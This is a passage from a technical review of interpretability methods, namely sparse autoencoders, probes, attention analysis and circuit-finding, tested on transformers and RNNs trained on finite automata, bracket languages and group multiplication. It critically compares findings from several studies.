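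Levinson then applied the method to layer 20 of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, using an existing SAE with 16,384 latents. Unlike in the earlier tests, there were no known belief states to compare the results against. The method found 13 candidate groups of latents whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. To test each group, Levinson fitted linear models that predict the probabilities of 50 next tokens, either from the position inside the shape or from the best single latent in the group. A group passed if the position predicted these probabilities significantly better than the single latent did.

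Five of the 13 candidates passed, either near the corners, in the interior or in both places. None of the three control groups, which were built from randomly chosen latents, passed. (The results table's caption mentions a control group that passed in the interior, but neither the table's rows nor the text shows one.) With so few controls, the contrast is weak. If passing were unrelated to whether a group was a candidate or a control, five passes among the 16 groups would all fall on candidates about 29% of the time. Only three random groups looked enough like a triangle or tetrahedron to be tested, which is somewhat more telling.

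The test also doesn't rule out tiling as firmly as Levinson suggests. A position in a triangle takes two independent numbers to specify, and a single latent supplies only one, so three latents that each mark one corner, with no mixing of beliefs, could together predict more than any one of them. A fairer comparison would let the rival model use two or three latents as well.

Levinson also pushed activations towards a chosen corner and checked whether the generated text changed accordingly. The best candidate, which seems to track grammatical person, scored 0.419, while one of the random controls scored 0.358. Only that candidate both passed the prediction test and could be steered, and Levinson treats the result as preliminary.

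### Latents for the parts of a grammar

It is clearer what a network should store when it is trained on a formal language than when it is trained on data from an HMM. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages and trained SAEs on the activations after the first layer. Two of the languages are not regular. Dyck-2 contains matched brackets of two types, nested to any depth. Expr contains arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and processing them requires counting the expressions still to come. The count starts at 1, rises by one at an operator that takes two arguments, falls by one at a digit, and has no upper limit.

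The third language is a fragment of English with subjects, verbs and objects. Menon and colleagues wrote it as a context-free grammar, which can also describe non-regular languages, but the only recursion in this one joins phrases into lists, so a DFA can recognise the language. Working through the rules gives a minimal DFA over word classes with ten states, including the garbage state. The latents could therefore be checked against the target automaton, although Menon and colleagues did not do so.

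| Last word | States it can lead to | Correlation of its latent |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 1 | 0.964 |
| Adverb | 1 | 0.999 |
| Adjective | 2: in a subject or in an object | 0.985 |
| Conjunction | 3: after a subject, after an object, or after a verb or adverb | 0.932 |
| Noun or pronoun | 2: in a subject or in an object | None listed |

The verb and adverb latents match states of the minimal automaton almost perfectly, but the last word alone identifies those two states, which makes the match less impressive. For the other word classes, the state also depends on earlier words. After a noun, for example, it depends on whether a verb has already occurred, because a subject must be followed by a verb or a conjunction, while an object can end the sentence. None of the latents that Menon and colleagues list makes this distinction. They searched for word classes by hand, so the dictionaries may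 contain latents that do.

The latents for the other two languages are more interesting because those languages do require memory. In Expr, one latent tracked whether one more expression was needed, with a correlation of 0.972. In Dyck-2, one tracked whether at least 11 brackets were open (0.924).

Whether an SAE worked depended heavily on its settings. Menon and colleagues replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how often the network still produced valid strings. They compared SAEs with a penalty on latent strengths against "top-k" SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents and set the rest to zero. They also varied how they rescaled the SAE's inputs and reconstructions. For the English fragment, top-k SAEs averaged 92% valid strings without rescaling and 0.4% when both were rescaled. No variant with the penalty averaged above 1.2%. These averages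 cover many dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, so some individual settings may have worked even where the average was low.

The interventions gave the most troubling result. Menon and colleagues gave the Expr network an unfinished string and fixed the counter latent at its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum. If the network relied on this latent, the number of expressions it then wrote should have changed. In all four examples they show, it still wrote the right number. Fixing the adjective latent in the English network at about ten different values also had no visible effect.

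The English network must use the fact that the last word was an adjective, since only a noun can follow. Menon and colleagues fixed the latent at every word, so the network could not have used its normal value from another position. The information must have reached the next layer through other latents, perhaps ones that identify individual words. A latent can match a state almost perfectly even when the network uses other latents in the same dictionary for its computation.

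Menon and colleagues then changed the SAE's training to favour latents with causal effects. They took the latent strengths l₁ and l₂ at two similar positions in a string and added a penalty for the difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂).

Here g is everything that turns latents into output scores, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty is small when mixing the latents mixes the outputs in the same proportion. With this penalty, raising the adjective latent made nouns more likely, as it should, but larger changes sharply reduced the share of grammatical sentences.

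Training with this penalty produced causal latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Menon and colleagues note that each of these word classes determines which words may follow, wherever it appears in the sentence. What may follow a noun or conjunction depends on its role, which the network computes with attention. The penalty favours latents whose effect on the output is nearly linear, and attention is far from linear. They also found no causal latents for brackets or for the expression counter. The training therefore produced causal latents only where the last word was enough, not where an automaton has to remember earlier input.

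### When the dictionary itself is at fault

Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure by keeping the activations fixed and changing the dictionary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the encoder of every type of SAE has built-in assumptions about the shape of concepts, and that these determine what the SAE can find.

In a standard SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network that counts modulo 3 places its three states along a line. Any latent that is active at the middle state is then also active at at least one of the outer states. If the states are equally common, its F1 score for the middle state can't exceed 0.67. If another network places the states at the corners of a triangle, a flat boundary can separate each one from the other two. Both networks could give the same answers and have the same minimal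 automaton.

A top-k SAE makes different assumptions. Its latents compete, which makes the regions where they activate more flexible, but those regions depend mainly on angles. It also activates the same number of latents, k, for every input. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on five artificial clusters that ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions, and it reconstructed each cluster well only when k exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions.

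They designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each latent has a point of its own in activation space and responds to nearby activations:

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²).

Here wᵢ is the point for latent i, and λ controls how quickly the response falls off with distance. Sparsemax turns the results into strengths that add up to one, most of which are zero. On artificial clusters that no flat boundary could separate, standard SAEs never scored an F1 above 0.5, while SpaDE reached 1.

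Hindupur and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on the English fragment and compared four types of SAE with 256 latents each. In the middle of the network, the word classes formed clusters with different numbers of dimensions. SpaDE's best latents matched word classes with an F1 of 1. Two types with flat boundaries scored lower, and their best sparsity level varied by word class.

All four dictionaries saw the same activations, so the lower scores come from the dictionaries, not from information missing in the network. The comparison favoured the older types, because Hindupur and colleagues reported the best results for those types from a range of settings but fixed SpaDE's sparsity setting in advance on other data. They don't present SpaDE as the best choice everywhere, and it sometimes split a single cluster among several latents. The test also scored word classes, which can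 be identified from the last word, so it is still unknown whether SpaDE would find states that depend on memory.

SAEs can fall short even when the network really does use a few discrete directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of K vectors, one for each active neuron. An SAE is supposed to find exactly these vectors. The study compared an SAE trained on the MLP's outputs with a transcoder, a similar dictionary that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's vectors were on average 52.6% closer to the true ones, measured by cosine similarity, and its error was 3.8 times lower.

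The SAE did much worse than a dictionary with access to the computation's inputs, even though the assumption of sparse, discrete directions is true here. Many different sums of vectors can reproduce the same outputs, and an SAE has no data besides those outputs to distinguish between them.

### Building the states in

Another response is to change the network so that its internal states are discrete. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced the output of each transformer module they modified with the sum of the k most similar vectors, called codes, from a fixed list. They then trained the network further to work under this restriction. With k = 1, each module's output is a single code, so nobody has to decide which slightly different activations count as the same state.

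Tamkin and colleagues tested their sparse codes on a finite-state machine with 100 states, each with ten possible successors chosen at random. The training strings spelled out each state as two digits, so the sequence of states 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. In the last three MLP layers, they found codes that each activated on the second digit of one particular state. These codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron with the same recall.

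The codes also had the causal effect that Menon and colleagues failed to find with ordinary SAEs. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, the network's predictions moved most of the way to those of the new state. Replacing codes in a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect, which indicates that the network stores the state in several layers. This redundancy is another possible reason why fixing the value of a single SAE latent can leave the output unchanged.

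The restriction reduced the share of valid transitions from 96.8% in the original network to 63.7% in the version whose codes Tamkin and colleagues analysed. A version with 128 codes active at once reached 95.8%, but its internal state is a combination of 128 codes and no longer a single label. A version with k = 1 in the attention modules only reached 96.4%, but it left the MLPs, where the state codes appeared, unrestricted.

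The task is also easier than it looks, because the last two digits determine the current state. The network has to combine them and track their order, but it doesn't have to remember anything from earlier in the string. A code for "odd" in a network trained on parity would be much stronger evidence that the method can find a state the network has to remember.

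## Attention and circuit analyses tested against known automata

Probes and sparse dictionaries help researchers find a network's states. Circuit analysts also want to know which attention heads and neurons compute those states. A known automaton helps less with identifying these components, because it determines what information the network must store after each prefix but not where the network stores it. Analysts have mostly used automata to predict what they would find, and then checked whether trained networks match those predictions.

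### Bracket matching without a visible stack

Attention patterns, which show how strongly each position draws on earlier ones, are the easiest part of a transformer to inspect. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained transformers on matched brackets to find out whether these patterns reveal how a network does its task. They used two types of bracket and at most four levels of nesting, which makes the language regular. An automaton only has to remember which brackets are open and in what order, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such lists. (A complete DFA also needs a garbage state.)

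A programmer would keep the list of open brackets in a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. Only the top of the stack matters for predicting a closing bracket, so an analyst would expect nearly all the attention to go to the last bracket that is still open. Other researchers had built a transformer by hand that works this way and reported similar patterns in trained networks.

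Wen and colleagues trained networks with two layers, each with one attention head, on strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most did not have the stack-like attention pattern. The patterns also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. To measure this variation, the team summed the squared differences between two networks' attention weights on the same string. Over 40 random starts, the sum averaged 2.20 for networks that received each symbol's position and 2.27 for networks that did not, compared with 2.85 for attention patterns drawn entirely at random.

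A theorem explains why so many patterns work. It concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. Let u be the vector of an opening bracket, u′ the vector of the closing bracket that matches it, and v₁ and v₂ the vectors of any two closing brackets. If the network predicts as well as possible at every length, and every bracket contributes something to the result, then

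(u − u′)ᵀ M (v₁ − v₂) = 0.

M combines the learned attention parameters of the second layer, so that uᵀMv is the attention score of an earlier bracket u when the network has just read v. Wen and colleagues' balance condition requires the gap between the scores of u and its partner u′ to be the same whichever closing bracket the network has just read. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so the weights of the two partners always have the same ratio. The network can then learn contributions that cancel at this ratio, so that completed pairs drop out of the sum and only the unclosed brackets remain.

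The proof that a perfect network needs this balance resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool for regular languages. Inserting the same matched pair into a string many times doesn't change the correct prediction. But if each pair left even a small remainder in the sum, enough pairs would outweigh the contribution of the bracket that is still open.

Uniform attention gives every earlier position the same score, so the condition holds automatically. After "[()", for example, the network adds a contribution for "[" at depth 1 and one for "(" at depth 2, and the ")" cancels the second. The remaining contribution identifies the open square bracket, which is enough to determine that the only closing bracket allowed is "]". Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with uniform attention can generate the language at any length, given a marker at the start of the string. Networks they trained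 with attention fixed at uniform exceeded 99% accuracy.

The attention pattern of such a network contains no trace of the stack. But in the proof's construction, the sum that attention produces after a closing bracket depends only on the list of open brackets, so a probe at that point could recover the automaton's state. An analyst who looked only at the attention weights would miss the state, because the sum combines those weights with the contributions they scale.

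A tidy attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, and it got more than 96% right. Some of its layers attended mainly to closing brackets. This pattern looks meaningful but does not help with copying, which the network can do through the residual stream without using attention.

They also prove a similar result about weights. For any single weight matrix in a large enough random transformer, one can delete other weights in two different ways to get two networks that share that matrix but compute different functions.

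Wen and colleagues limit their claim to methods that examine individual components in isolation, which they call "myopic". They say it does not contradict work that traces whole circuits, and that interpretable attention patterns can still emerge. The balance condition supports this, because it describes how several parts of the network work together. Networks that violated the condition more tended to do worse on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, where the trained networks were far from perfect. Training the networks to give the same output when matched brackets were added in front of a string reduced the violations and improved accuracy at these lengths.

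### Simplified networks that fail on new strings

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did find the stack-like pattern. Their two-layer transformers learned brackets of 20 types nested up to ten deep, the same language that Sharma and colleagues used for their deletion tests. The first layer computed the depth at each position, and the second attended to the last open bracket, much as in the hand-built transformer. They then asked whether the usual ways of simplifying such a network preserve its behavior.

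An attention score compares a vector from the current position, called the query, with a vector from an earlier position, called the key. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's keys and queries either by keeping only the few directions in which these vectors vary most or by replacing each vector with the nearest of k cluster centres, as in the k-means method of extracting automata. Separately, they left the vectors unchanged and gave all the attention to the position with the highest score. They compared each simplified network's predictions with those of the original.

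On bracket structures that had occurred in training, four directions were enough for the simplified network to agree with the original almost always. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often differed from it. The original also got about 75% of closing brackets right in strings nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified network with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded, so an analyst who relied on it would have underestimated the original.

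Giving all the attention to one position would instead have led an analyst to overestimate the original network. The modified network matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions capture only coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. That is often enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones require finer distinctions. Clustering or compressing activations has the same weakness as extracting an automaton, because fidelity on one set of strings is weak evidence of fidelity on another.

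Larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code showed similar gaps. The simplified networks matched the originals better on Java than on other programming languages. The largest gaps came from simplifying a head that helps copy names from earlier in the code. This reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. These tests simplified only one head or layer at a time, so simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

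### Two mechanisms for one automaton

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that networks can learn the same automaton in two ways. Their networks read a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects and predicted the order after each one. The possible orders are the states, so the minimal automaton has 6 states for three objects and 120 for five. Both are permutation automata, because any rearrangement can be undone. Most of the networks were copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, fine-tuned on sequences of 100 rearrangements.

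In one mechanism, which Li and colleagues call associative, after layer l a position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements. This mechanism resembles the pairing construction from the theory of shortcuts.

The other mechanism computes parity first. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps needed for a given rearrangement is either always even or always odd. The parity of the final order therefore depends only on how many odd rearrangements the sequence contains, which a transformer can count in a few layers. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, and the network finds the right one among the rest by an associative process.

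Li and colleagues used probes and patching to tell the mechanisms apart. In both kinds of network, the length of sequence on which a linear probe could recover the current order roughly doubled with each layer. A probe for parity succeeded at all lengths from an early layer onwards in the networks that start from parity, but only in the last layer or not at all in the associative networks.

For patching, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the network on the altered version, and restored the original activations at one layer for all positions up to a chosen point. They scored the result as

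(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered),

where D is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. A score of 1 means that the restored activations fully bring back the original answer. In associative networks, the prefix that they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as the pairing construction predicts. The networks that start from parity showed the same growth, but with a wide middle region in which the score was about one half. There, the restored activations brought back everything about the order except its parity, because the last position had already received the parity in an earlier layer.

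The two methods always agreed on which mechanism a network used. The attention patterns were consistent with this, since only the networks that start from parity had heads that attend to odd rearrangements. In these networks, the activations for the six orders of three objects formed a triangular prism, with parity varying along its length and the three clusters arranged around it. Separate latents for parity and cluster might therefore describe such a network better than one latent per state, as with the modulo-6 counter built from two smaller counters.

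Both kinds of network were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences, and then accuracy fell steeply. The associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others. When they failed, they began to get the order and its parity wrong at the same length, while the other networks began to get the order wrong first and still got the parity right at somewhat longer lengths. An automaton extracted from short sequences would be identical for both, but the errors on longer sequences show which mechanism a network uses.

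Li and colleagues caution that a mechanism must produce these patterns, but that the patterns do not prove the mechanism. Their training experiments provide some independent support. Networks first trained to predict only parity went on to learn the mechanism that starts from parity, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended towards the associative one. Pretraining on artificial documents with recurring topics always led to the associative mechanism. Without either kind of training, the order of the training data alone could determine which mechanism a network learned. There is also fairly strong evidence that none of the networks updated the order one step per layer or computed the whole answer in a fixed number of layers.

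### States in neurons and in noisy orbits

A transformer can avoid both mechanisms if it writes down the state after each step. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style transformer to do this on three 60-element groups, including the integers modulo 60. At each step, the network sees all the inputs and the states it has written so far, and writes the next state.

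Patching showed that the MLPs produced most of the increase in the correct state's output score, with the last MLP alone accounting for 72%. Of the 3,600 combinations of a previous state and an input, 60 lead to any given state, and many neurons in the last MLP were active mainly on the 60 that lead to one particular state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP to a state, compared with 79.6% in the layer before and 38.7% in the one before that. In the last MLP, 15.5% of the neurons matched their state's 60 combinations perfectly.

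They also compared the sets of active neurons, N and N′, for pairs of prompts:

overlap = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|.

The overlap was close to 1 when both prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network has recovered the automaton.

The analysis has recovered the automaton's transition function, but the model stores the current state in the text it writes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the last written state with a wrong one, accuracy fell to 1.7%, whereas errors in earlier states made almost no difference. The separation between states in these neurons is partly expected, because they lie just before the output, which is the name of the state. A more informative result is that prompts with the same answer activate nearly the same neurons, since a network could produce one answer through several different sets of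 neurons.

After Zhang and colleagues trained the network with wrong states mixed in, it handled a wrong last state 89.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, they left some states out of the training text, and probes could then read the next three states from the activations at a single position, which suggests that the network had learned to take several steps internally.

The network did not generalize reliably beyond its training lengths. Trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs, it got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30. The neurons may implement the transition table almost perfectly, but the network also has to find the right input for each step, which the table does not describe.

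Hidden states can look discrete even when the network has no separate stable point for each one. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained RNNs to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model (HMM). When they switched off the noise, the network's activity always settled at a single point, whereas an analyst might expect a stable point for each HMM state, with noise occasionally pushing the network from one to another.

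With the noise on, the hidden state moved around a closed loop, lingering in regions that each favoured one output symbol and jumping quickly between them. In an RNN trained on a two-state HMM, Torre and colleagues traced these jumps to two groups of three neurons. Larger populations, about 70 neurons in all, gradually accumulated the noise until it activated one of the small groups, which started a jump. Silencing a small group kept the network in its current region, and doubling the group's activity made the network overshoot the next region. Disturbing unrelated neurons did not stop the jumps.

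The slow regions do not have to correspond to the HMM's states. Torre and colleagues used HMMs with two to five states in a chain, and the RNNs formed no extra slow regions as the number of states grew. Instead, the RNNs produced the finer differences in output by changing how the output weights lined up with the loop. K-means would therefore probably find two states in a network that imitates a five-state process. That need not be an error, because these RNNs only had to reproduce the output's statistics, not track a state that the input determines. But neither the HMM nor a list of clusters describes the mechanism.

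### Three explanations of group multiplication

Three teams gave three different accounts of how a network with a single hidden layer computes the product of two group elements, x and y. This task is one step of a permutation automaton if we treat x as the current state and y as the next symbol. The teams disagreed even though the task is very small. For the rearrangements of five objects, there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can check every answer.

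Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that it multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each element x of a group by a matrix ρ(x), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. On this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer z by

tr[ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z⁻¹)].

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and the score is highest when z is the product.

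Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the numbers entering most neurons took only a few distinct values. These values correspond to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. For example, all rearrangements that move the fifth object to the second place form a coset.

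One of their example neurons can be read as a check on whether the fifth object ends up in first place. It adds two numbers. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the earlier rearrangement puts the fifth object in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of those places the later rearrangement moves to the front. The sum is zero exactly when the two places are the same, which means that the fifth object ends up in front. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active, and the fifth object is not in front. If the sum is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, the same output as a match, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of object and place, identify the product of the two rearrangements.

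Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the networks. The table gives averages over 128 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the weights that encode x and y | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to each neuron | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one input only | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

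In the last row, replacing the network's nonlinearity with the absolute value reduced its already small error, although such a change would normally damage a network. The coset account predicts this improvement, because the absolute value is zero only when the sum is zero, so one neuron can do what would otherwise take two. Stander and colleagues also removed every neuron whose inputs did not follow cosets, and 126 of the 128 networks lost no accuracy.

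Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits an algorithm based on cosets equally well. They prove, for instance, that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlation with the trace formula that the networks' outputs show. They found no sign that the networks store or multiply the matrices, except in the simple case where the "matrix" is a single number, 1 for even rearrangements and −1 for odd ones.

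Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices do appear in the weights, but only through their effect on a small set of vectors, which they merely shuffle. For five objects, the set can consist of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each part of the network built on such a set B computes

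f(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′),

where the sum runs over all pairs b and b′ from B, and a is a fixed vector. Each term corresponds to a neuron. The ReLU is zero when the product of x and y moves b′ to b. Otherwise the neuron may be active, and it then lowers the scores of answers z that would move b′ to b. The correct answer tends to lose the least.

The formula explains the earlier teams' observations. Since ρ(x) only shuffles the vectors, bᵀρ(x)a can take five values, one for each vector that b may correspond to. Stander and colleagues noticed these distinct values. The weights also resemble the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues reported, but the neuron adds two numbers rather than multiplying two matrices.

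To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a lower limit on a network's accuracy. The program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. It then calculates the margin by which the correct answer wins in the idealised version, and how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. Where the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation should give a strong guarantee with less computation.

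For rearrangements of five objects, the program ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Using only the earlier explanations, Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee with less computation than checking every input.

The interventions of Stander and colleagues, together with the absence of any matrix product, count strongly against the original account. They don't separate the coset account from Wu and colleagues' account, because in both, what matters about a neuron is when its input is zero. The proofs favour Wu and colleagues' account because it specifies enough of the network to support a guarantee. For more than half of the networks, though, it gave no guarantee of 95%. Those networks may work in some other way, or they may deviate too much from the account for the method to succeed. The failure to get a guarantee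 from the earlier explanations is evidence against them but doesn't refute them, because someone might find a better proof.

The disputed accounts all produce the same multiplication table, so the table could not help to choose between them. *Learning words in groups* (2025) has since extended the task to longer expressions in two elements and their inverses, and again analyses the networks in terms of representations. Smaller groups do not guarantee agreement either. Friedman and colleagues point to earlier findings that small networks trained on modular addition, which is one step of a cyclic counter, use several quite different algorithms.

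### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can know a network's circuit in advance only if they build it in themselves. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, turns programs in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. The programmer knows which head or MLP carries out each step, so researchers can check a tool's description of the circuit as well as of the behaviour. But compiled weights tend to be much tidier than trained ones, with separate dimensions for separate variables, so a tool that works on them may fail on an ordinary network.

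InterpBench, a collection of transformers, partly closes this gap. Its developers trained each network with interchange interventions, so that chosen components behave like the steps of a known program and the others have little effect on the output. The weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the training still rewarded the network for having a particular circuit. Ordinary training scores only the answers, and the results of Li and colleagues show that networks trained this way can produce the same answers through different mechanisms.

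Sun and Toneva calibrated their method on compiled networks before applying it to language models. They wrote six algorithms for detecting permutations by hand as RASP programs, and produced the variants with a technique from InterpBench's developers. For the language models, they used the Mary and John task, where other researchers had already described the circuits. Their similarity score averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits the earlier finding that the families use different circuits. However, the descriptions of those circuits came from interpretability tools, so this comparison checks one tool against others.

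In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two automated circuit-finding methods to five language models on six tasks. Both methods estimate how much each component contributes to the answer. For each method, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of components for each example and kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. The heads and MLPs in the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, by the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for neurons. One of the methods found circuits for different tasks that had an average overlap of 0.56 with each other. With that method, deleting another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as deleting the task's own. These figures don't show which method is more accurate, because the true circuits are unknown.

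A network trained on a known automaton would not settle this on its own, since the automaton doesn't show which of the network's components track the state. But it allows a more demanding test than language models do. Researchers could run both circuit-finding methods on the two kinds of network that Li, Guo and Andreas trained, which track the same states by different mechanisms. A good method should find the heads that attend to odd rearrangements in one kind of network and not in the other. Experimenters can push a network towards one mechanism during training, which provides a partial check that doesn't depend on any interpretability tool.
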